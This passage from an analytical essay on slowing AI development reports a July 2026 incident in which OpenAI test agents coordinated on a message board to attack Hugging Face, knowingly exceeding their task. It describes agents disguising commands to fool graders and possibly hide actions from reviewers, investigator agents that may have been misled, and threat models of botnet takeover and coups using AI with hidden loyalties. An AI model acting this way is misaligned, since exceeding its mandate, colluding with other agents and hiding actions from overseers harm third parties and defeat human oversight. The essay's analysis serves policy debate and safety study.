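Missing instructions are at most a partial explanation for the attack, though Kervin (2026) blames them in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, because nobody had told the agents not to hack a startup. The agents had been told to use only the specified flaw, and their written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over the harm it might do, then continued when a fellow agent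 posted "GO". A few declined to take part, but at the height of the attack more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined in.

### What the investigators could read

The investigation was short of human attention, just as everyday supervision is. Wijk and colleagues had three investigators and six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, one person reading full-time would need about 34 years to read them all.

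The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

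The records were not entirely reliable either, because about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as something else. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated grader rather than people. But the same technique could also hide an agent's actions from a human reviewer, so a company that read every transcript might still not know what its agents had done.

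### Whether a more capable group could cause a catastrophe

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the small amount of damage should not reassure anyone, because a more capable group of agents whose aims departed just as far from what their developers wanted could do catastrophic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

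AI models' hacking ability is growing fast enough to make part of this plausible. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend. Even at the February rate, tasks would be 2.4 times as long in 6 months and 5.9 times as long in 12. The Zero Energy result came less than three months after Amodei's essay. Agents also gain from working together, since Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

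Taking over the internet and keeping it is much harder than breaking into one company. The agents would have to defeat many different systems at once while security teams around the world worked to remove them. They would also need somewhere to run, and most hijacked computers lack the expensive chips that frontier models require. In July the agents ran on OpenAI's machines. Activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply by 12 July, partly because many runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators had identified. A botnet of ordinary malicious software could outlast the agents that built it, but without their skill at evading removal.

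It is also unclear whether equally misaligned agents would attempt anything so destructive. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and some raised ethical objections to particular tactics. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. A larger and more damaging version of the July attack seems quite possible within Amodei's window. A lasting takeover of the whole internet would require several further abilities that no test has yet demonstrated, and nothing published so far supports expecting one that soon.

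### The case that engineers can fix this

The incident also had several ordinary causes. OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks without rewarding them for stopping, left a shared service exposed to them, and failed to run its monitors on the test. It calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that a model can compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym over 100 times less often when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Since July, the company has isolated its test environments more strictly and begun training models to stop safely when a task is broken. On this reading, the incident was an industrial accident, and such accidents become rarer as engineers learn from them.

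Incidents at other companies give this view some support. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most of these cases, including OpenAI's, the models exploited basic weaknesses such as exposed credentials, which are the easiest kind to remove.

But OpenAI's first repair lasted only days. After the outage in early July, OpenAI closed known security holes and rebuilt the service the agents had been using, which also erased their messages. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The estimate that monitors would have caught the attack also relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident. And newer models are not clearly better behaved. In September the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often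 than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other organisations rely on.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". At the end of August, it was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra also calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it "might be the last one we get".

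Safeguards also have to improve as the number of agents grows. If a 100-fold reduction had applied directly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would have remained, and even that might be too many, since a single agent started the message board. If the world's capacity to run agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, there could be 100 times as many agents in three years, which would bring the number of attackers back to 700.

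## Jobs, wages and political power when human work is not needed

Abundant AI work could also harm people even if every agent does exactly what its owner asks. If agents are cheaper than people, employers need fewer workers. Governments may then depend less on the people they govern, and a leader who wants to break the law may no longer need soldiers and officials who could refuse. Unlike an escaped agent, a fall in wages has well-known remedies that don't restrict AI development, so anyone who argues for a slowdown on this basis has to show that those remedies would fail or come too late.

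### Why automation can raise wages and then lower them

Automation pushes pay both up and down. Suppose a firm needs both drafting and negotiating to win contracts, and software takes over the drafting. Each negotiator has many more drafts to work with, so an hour of negotiating earns the firm more, which pushes negotiators' pay up. But the people who used to write the drafts also look for work as negotiators, which pushes pay down. Pay tends to rise while people still have plenty of other tasks to move to, and to fall when only a few are left.

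Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build a model of the whole economy on this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, the economy needs many different tasks that cannot easily replace each other. People can do all of them, and machines can do a share Φ, which grows over time. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, then

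output = 1 ÷ (Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)² ÷ L)

wage = output² × (1 − Φ)² ÷ L²

K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. One machine does as much of an automatable task as one person. The formulas hold until Φ reaches K ÷ (K + L). Beyond that point, people and machines are interchangeable, and a worker earns only what a machine earns, which is 1. The table shows the results with ten machines for every worker.

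| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple as automation rises to 70% of tasks, then fall by nearly 80%. Almost all of the fall happens while at least a tenth of tasks are still done only by people. Pay could therefore rise for decades, leading people to conclude that automation is good for workers, and then fall over the next five years.

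Investment in machines can delay the fall in wages. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 rather than 1.2, because the extra machine output makes the remaining human tasks very valuable. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, wages can drop even while some tasks still require humans. If machines can do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are.

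Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race, starting from an economy where machines already do 61% of tasks. In the first, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year indefinitely, wages keep growing, and output rises about 2% a year. The next two assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, so machines eventually do them all, after 20 years in one case and five in the other. Wages collapse in both, after about three years in the faster one, and output growth settles at 18% a year. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages also collapse, but begin to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

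These results depend on what else is scarce. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even in the first scenario. If AI also speeds up research, as in the explosive-growth models, better technology can raise wages again after the collapse. Society can also reserve some jobs for people, such as judging and the priesthood, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing.

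*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more reassuring about pay. Once AI can do any job given enough compute, no employer will pay a person more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. This caps pay while output keeps growing with the stock of chips, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. People could still find work, because compute would remain scarce and because some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, might never be worth automating. Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI, since workers could otherwise set up an AI-free zone and keep producing what they did before.

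The two models disagree less than this suggests. Restrepo's guarantee applies to total wages, so some workers could lose badly, and it uses an economy with no compute as its baseline. In the table, the wage under full automation also equals the wage with no machines. Someone whose pay today depends on working alongside many machines could therefore still earn less than they do now. The guarantee also depends on human skill and compute being the only scarce resources, although Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of others.

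Restrepo adds that the speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, pay adjusts gradually as companies build data centres. But an occupation's pay can drop suddenly if the limit is what AI can do and a new model can do the last task that needed a human. The current chip shortage makes gradual adjustment more likely, but a big enough jump in AI's ability or efficiency could cause a sudden drop.

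### Employment so far

Dario Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) compares this prediction with Geoffrey Hinton's advice, ten years ago, that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI has since become common in medical imaging, but radiologists are now in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check patient histories, decide what is urgent and sign the report. In the model's terms, radiology is still on the rising part of the wage curve.

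The most worrying data come from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group was thus 19% smaller than if it had grown as fast as the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%.

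Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain. Some economists blame the sharp rise in interest rates, which began at about the same time. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that rates affect hiring overall but do not adequately explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked. Their summary of the August data, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But it also gives serious reasons for doubt: the gap shrinks once the analysis accounts for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do.

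Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested the link to AI more directly in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Most users put the time they saved into other tasks. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

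That is good evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a firm adopts AI and then stops hiring juniors. AI may still be part of the cause, because a firm may hold back on hiring if it expects AI to do the work soon. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before agents could work for hours on their own.

More recent American data are mixed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October the Budget Lab at Yale found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the Lab's earlier analysis, which found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. But a policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR cites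 further studies that found less hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and Britain.

AI may also be affecting employment outside the technology industry. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, describes a Goldman Sachs report in which unemployment has been rising with AI exposure in fields such as finance and administration. An independent analyst found that trend productivity growth in the three sectors that use AI most had risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022. However, productivity can rise because firms produce more or because they employ fewer people, and both findings cover only the United States.

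AI should affect customer service jobs early, since chatbots do much the same work. SIEPR reports that in the ADP data, employment of early-career customer service representatives has fallen notably since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has held fairly steady or grown. So even in such an exposed occupation, employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than replacing everyone.

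On this evidence, AI has not reduced overall employment but has probably begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some occupations, though it is unclear by how much. If so, the damage may take years to show. The economist Claudia Sahm, quoted in EconoTimes, asked where senior people will come from if junior jobs disappear. A firm that saves money on trainees can hope to hire experienced staff from its competitors later, but this cannot work if every firm does it.

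### Helping workers with or without a slowdown

Korinek and Suh work out what a government would do if it cared only about wages. In the 20-year scenario, it would leave automation alone for about 14 years, then slow it enough to keep some tasks for people. Wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost everything it could have produced.

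Redistribution could protect incomes at a much lower cost. In the last row of the table, the machines' owners receive 10 of the 11 units of output. A 37% tax on that income, divided equally among the workers, would return each worker to the peak income of 4.7. The owners would keep 6.3, compared with the 2.5 they earned when wages peaked. Such a tax would discourage some investment, and owners might move their machines abroad, but output could fall a good deal from 11 units before reaching the 7.2 produced when wages peaked.

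Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, favours this approach if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains, or give everyone a capital account. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income it earns. For the nearer future, Amodei proposes training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which would pay people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries.

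Wage insurance and rewards for avoiding layoffs would do little for young people looking for a first job, who seem to be losing most. They have no previous salary to insure and no employer to keep them on. Employers who expect to lose a tax benefit whenever they dismiss someone may even become more reluctant to hire beginners. A subsidy for hiring and training young people would fit the evidence better.

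Some economists argue for slowing the replacement of workers. Nils Lehr and Restrepo found in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022) that a temporary tax on a disruptive technology can make society better off, because workers need time to move into new occupations. Amodei also wants policy to gain time by slowing job loss. Both ideas concern how fast employers replace people, which governments can influence without restricting the development of new models.

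A pause in training new models would give workers limited protection, because employers could keep adopting existing models. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, so much of the effect of today's models is probably still to come. A pause would help more against the sudden drop in pay that follows when a new model can do the last task in an occupation that still needed a human, but only if workers and governments used the time to prepare.

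Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants a much longer halt. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls on governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, since that combination would let companies replace people wholesale. Developers would instead build powerful tools for people to use. Governments could lift the limit once they had the scientific understanding and the institutions to go further safely. The limit would protect jobs more thoroughly than a short pause, but if it lasted for decades, it would cause the growing losses that Korinek and Suh calculate, unless the tools could deliver most of the same benefits.

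### Political influence without economic leverage

Taxes and capital accounts work only if governments are willing to impose them on the owners of AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that this willingness could fade as human work loses its value. People have some control over states and companies through voting and law, but also because neither can function without them. A government that neglects its schools and hospitals ends up with poorer taxpayers and weaker soldiers, and a company that mistreats its staff may face a strike. If AI did the work, the government could live on taxes from a few AI companies, and a strike would not disrupt production.

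This outcome can happen without anyone intending it. A ministry that lets AI make its decisions may work faster and more cheaply than one that keeps people in charge, so others feel pressure to copy it. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. For example, as more income goes to the owners of AI, they can spend more on lobbying and the media, which makes it harder for voters to get that income taxed.

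Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a similar danger in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of governments with plenty of oil or minerals to invest little in their people because the money arrives whether or not the people prosper. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in people much further, since it could replace nearly all human work.

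The record of oil-rich states gives this argument only partial support. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth goes together with less democratic government. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Some of the link Ross found may exist because many oil producers were already autocracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered large offshore fields in 1969 and has remained one. It saves much of the revenue in a public fund. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. A state that doesn't depend on taxing its people's work can therefore still treat them well, but their power over it seems to depend largely on the institutions they had beforehand.

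Comparing AI to oil is too gloomy in one way. Oil revenue often goes straight to the government, whereas several competing private companies own the leading AI models, so no single ruler automatically controls the income. But the comparison is also too hopeful, because Norway still needed teachers, engineers and soldiers throughout its oil boom. Its success can't show that democracy would survive if the state needed almost nobody's work.

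Pensioners are a better example of people who keep their influence without working. They produce little that employers or armies need, yet many democracies spend more on them than on any other group, because they vote and the law entitles them to their pensions. Many also own homes and shares. If voting, law and ownership can protect a fifth of the population, they might protect everyone. The weakness of the comparison is that workers, who still have economic leverage, also have reasons to defend pensions, because many have retired parents and they expect to grow old themselves.

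Timing therefore matters more than the choice between a basic income, capital accounts and public compute. People are more likely to win a lasting share of AI's income while employers and governments still need them. They probably have some time, because in the table workers still receive 38% of output at 80% automation, and the real economy shows no general loss of jobs yet. Voters still have influence too. Amodei says a public backlash has made policymakers unusually open to regulating AI, and he calls this democratic accountability working as it should.

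A short pause would delay the loss of leverage but not prevent it, so it would help mainly if legislators were already working on reforms and needed more time to finish them. Drago and Laine prefer to steer the technology. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, to spread it widely, and to reduce its catastrophic risks so that governments have less reason to centralize control of it. This would keep more people economically useful for longer, but Restrepo's ceiling on wages would still apply once AI could do the whole job more cheaply than a person using it.

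### Seizing power without human help

Voting and law protect people only if somebody enforces them, and leaders who want to ignore them have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev gave up their coup after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

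They describe three ways it could happen. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, then wait for the government and armed forces to deploy copies of it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons far better than anyone who might resist. An intelligence explosion would make the third easier, since a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage.

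Replacing soldiers with copies of one AI model makes obedience more dangerous, because the copies would all obey or refuse together. Suppose a coup needs at least 60 of a country's 100 army units, and each unit has an even chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, the coup has about a 3% chance of getting the 60 it needs. If all 100 run on the same model and respond identically, the chance is 50%. Real soldiers watch what other units do and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so the chance with human soldiers would be higher than 3%. But soldiers can change their minds during a coup, while a model with a hidden loyalty would keep doing what its trainer intended.

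The same uniformity could also make AI a stronger safeguard against unlawful orders than any army. If developers succeeded in training a model to refuse such orders, every copy would refuse, and nobody could bribe or frighten the copies into obeying. Such training isn't reliable yet. In the July attack on Hugging Face, many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task, and most of those active on the message board joined in anyway.

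Physical force still depends on people, which is another obstacle for now. AI can already do much of the work of analysts and clerks, but soldiers still guard buildings and arrest people, and mechanics still maintain drones. Amodei acknowledges that a fully automated drone army sounds like science fiction today, though he thinks future governments could use one to entrench their power. Rival companies and branches of government would also have capable AI unless one group had gained a large lead. No one has yet carried out the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe, so their argument depends on how far armies and ministries are automated and who controls the automation.

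Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and secure them so that no insider can tamper with them alone. They also propose that more than one institution have access to the most powerful AI abilities, and that military AI obey the law rather than whoever is in command. Amodei's proposals deal mainly with governments. He suggests that courts or a legal panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that the law could ban their use inside the country. His proposals would also stop governments from getting round privacy law by buying citizens' data in bulk, and give anyone facing action by the state a right to advice from an AI as capable as the state's own.

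Letting courts switch off weapons would probably protect people better than a ban alone. A leader who is already breaking the law can ignore a ban, but cannot easily use weapons that a court can disable. Companies need limits too. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI. Anthropic has an independent trust that helps govern it, but outsiders have little reason to rely on arrangements that each company designs for itself.

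None of these safeguards requires slower AI development, and most would be worth having at any speed. But legislators have to pass them before the armed forces automate, and auditors need time to learn how to find hidden loyalties, so a slowdown could help if progress is as fast as Amodei expects. A slowdown that delayed public releases but let companies keep using their newest models internally could make a coup easier, because it would widen the gap between the insiders' AI and everyone else's. A slowdown meant to prevent a seizure of power would therefore have to cover both internal use and government projects.

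## Whether these risks are new in kind or familiar risks arriving faster

The second premise of the case for slowing down is that existing institutions could not handle the risks of abundant AI work, because those risks are new or exceed what the institutions can absorb. Governments have long dealt with criminals, dangerous machines, unemployment and coups. If abundant AI work only brought more of these problems, the police, regulators, welfare systems and courts that handle them now might be able to cope.

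### Three tests of newness

A risk can be new in any of three ways:

1. It has a cause that did not exist before. Until 1945, no single bomb could destroy a city.
2. A safeguard against it no longer works. Dynamite let one person do damage that had once taken many.
3. It develops too fast for responses that worked in the past. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour, before anyone could work out why.

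Many technologies pass at least one of these tests, and the world did not pause most of them. Passing a test means only that past success with similar risks is a poor guide to the new one. The table applies the tests to the four risks from the previous two sections.

| Risk | New cause? | Lost safeguard? | Too fast for past responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No | Partly, because attackers need fewer skilled accomplices | Yes for hacking, less so for biology |
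| Loss of control | Yes | Partly, because agents can deceive the tests meant to catch them | Yes |
| Job loss | Only if AI can also do the jobs people would move to | Not yet | Not yet |
| Seizure of power | No | Yes, once armies and ministries run on AI | Possibly, if one group gains a large lead |

People wanted to do great harm long before AI, but misusing AI lets more of them do it. Suppose 10,000 people would release a deadly virus if they knew how, but only one of them has the skill. If AI advice raised that to one in 100, there would be 100 potential attackers without anybody becoming more malicious.

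The case for a new cause is strongest for loss of control. Computer worms have spread further than their makers intended since the 1980s, but a worm cannot make a new plan when someone blocks it. In July, OpenAI's agents had a new message board within days after the company erased the old one.

The safeguard against job loss is that people can move to other work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of cash machines, which did not put all bank tellers out of work because tellers had other tasks to do. An AI system that also ran the bank's computers and advised its customers would leave tellers with far fewer tasks. If the same system could work for newspapers, consultancies and the government, the tellers would have trouble finding jobs there too. Employment data do not show this yet, so for now job loss is a familiar risk that could become a new one.

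Would-be dictators are also nothing new. The safeguard against them is that soldiers and officials can refuse to obey, and it will last as long as governments need those people.

Whether a risk arrives too fast to handle depends on how quickly institutions respond as well as on how quickly AI advances. A legislature that can pass a law in five months might manage a risk that would overwhelm one that takes five years.

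### A century of change in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the fullest case that speed alone could cause institutions to fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks readers to imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years. The first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

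If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. But people cannot think or learn ten times as fast, and elections, court cases and treaty talks would still take as long as they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second comparison, in which technology changed as fast as it really did but everybody was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. They calculate that this would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches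 human effort, or about 10-million-fold in ten years.

That seems to leave plenty of room for error, but the allowance for experiments is a guess. If extra thinking is a poor substitute for laboratories and equipment, even unlimited research effort might not be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones in medicine. This is a fair point about the total, but a hundred years of progress in mathematics would give legislators much less to do than the century that produced nuclear weapons, the contraceptive pill and the internet. The compressed century is therefore more convincing as a forecast of scientific knowledge than of how many crises governments would face.

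### How unsolved problems pile up

A simple queue shows why speed matters so much to institutions:

problems open at once = new problems per year × years needed to resolve each one

If one serious problem arrives each year and takes five years to resolve, five are open at any time. If ten arrive each year and each still takes five years to resolve, 50 are open. To get back to five, institutions would have to resolve each problem in six months.

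The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that institutions can work on any number of problems at once. Suppose a legislature can handle only five at a time and finishes one a year. If ten new problems arrive each year, the backlog grows by nine a year and reaches 90 after a decade.

Some problems also have a deadline. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of very capable AI. Before the race is decided, each country might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to a one-in-five chance of all of them, but once one of them has won, it would have no reason to share.

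On the other hand, one law can settle many problems. A rule that companies must pay for any harm their AI agents do would cover harms that nobody had foreseen. Institutions can also use AI to respond faster, though the steps that need people would limit the gain. Suppose a response takes five years, with two for research and drafting and three for consultation, negotiation and voting. Even if AI made the research and drafting instant, ten new problems a year would leave 30 open at any time. Governments may not get even that much help soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas cannot easily use the best publicly available models.

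Governments have responded to AI at very different speeds. According to the Civitas Institute, the US Congress has held dozens, if not hundreds, of hearings on AI since ChatGPT's release in 2022 without passing a law to check models before deployment, while California and New York have passed their own laws for frontier developers. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and that the European duty to report such incidents also has important limits. Without reporting, a government may not know there is an incident to respond to. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026, the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

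Most importantly, the queue omits the delay between an invention and the problems it causes. A legislature has nothing to resolve about a new laboratory method until the method starts to affect people. If a century's worth of inventions took several more decades to spread, problems might arrive hardly any faster than they do now.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world profoundly, but over decades, because people first have to turn a new method into useful products, then learn to use them, and then reorganise their work around them.

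Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

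Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improving AI would not remove these delays, because the delays lie outside the AI. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less than most people think.

They apply the same reasoning to the main dangers:

- Races to cut corners on safety are common in new industries, as they were among steamboat operators and meatpackers. They end when regulators make companies bear the cost of accidents.
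- A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot know whether the email is marketing or fraud. The best defences against misuse are therefore elsewhere, in email filters, secure browsers and controls on dangerous biological materials. Terrorists could also learn about bioweapons from the internet, and the same defences work either way.
- A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developer's or user's intent on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk because further research might show that its true probability is zero.

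They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI is easier to control, because it could not simply talk its way past the people supervising it.

The guide explicitly leaves out military AI, so it does not address coups by automated armies. It also acknowledges that regulation could fail if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene, and adds in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

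Narayanan and Kapoor separate jobs from security more clearly in their later work. Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their view of the economy but found the risks abnormal. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption protects jobs but not against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. For misuse, they rely on defenders having the advantage. Programs that search software for flaws have been far better than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they ended up helping mainly defenders. The transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

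The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound because slow adoption means institutions have time, but it is not evidence of what they will eventually face.

### Whether the end of a world is anything new

Some opponents of a pause accept that AI might replace humanity but deny that even this would be unprecedented. Farming threatened everything that mattered to a tribe of hunter-gatherers, and the wars and slavery that followed wiped out whole cultures, but the human species went on. These opponents argue that a future full of digital minds could likewise contain friendship, discovery and joy, even if humans were no longer at the centre of it, and that anyone who is glad earlier generations accepted such losses should accept this one. They may still want AI and people to live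 together peacefully, and would regard a violent end as a tragedy.

The comparison shows less than it seems to. Farming destroyed cultures, which is a reason to think a new technology might do so again, and the people it destroyed would have had good reason to slow it down. Other people also survived to learn from what had happened, whereas human extinction would leave no one to learn. The consolation also depends on digital minds being conscious, which nobody knows how to establish. By the tests above, the cause is still new whatever the value of digital life, because AI, unlike farming, could make plans of its own.

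The same people argue that as AI comes to drive most economic growth, it will make less and less sense to be enthusiastic about technology in general but make an exception for AI. This argument is more about the cost of a pause than about whether the risks are new.

### What the evidence of 2026 supports

On jobs and adoption, the year has gone much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Most American businesses still do not use AI, and total employment has held up even though the models have improved greatly. In *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, Narayanan now calls the automation of most cognitive work a possibility "worth taking seriously", but he still expects the effects to take decades. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicts that AI will do every task people can specify precisely, and people will do the work that nobody has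 yet defined. Whether wages hold up would then depend on how much of that work there is.

This year's evidence for the claim that AI favours defenders is more mixed. Software makers patched flaws at record rates, but AI-assisted attacks still rose in the autumn, mostly by exploiting weaknesses that standard precautions would have closed. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a protection, contributed to the problem.

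The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into their account. The harm happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so waiting until deployment to manage the risk would have been too late. Their paperclip robot fails safely because its early jobs are minor, but the July test gave agents the means to break into another company. OpenAI did tighten its safeguards, as their theory predicts, but only after the break-in.

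AI research may also avoid most of the delays they describe. A frontier developer invents the model, builds the product and is the first to use it, so it does not have to persuade a hospital to adopt it or retrain factory workers. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. METR's evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress makes that claim harder to defend, though Google found no such speed-up.

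Narayanan and Kapoor's own tests point the other way. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) reports on two case studies, in each of which agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* explains that each paper's original authors graded the results. Two papers are a small sample, but questions like these are closer to real research than tasks a computer can score. Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". That exception looks much more important now than when he and Kapoor put it in a footnote.

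### Slower development or a specific rule

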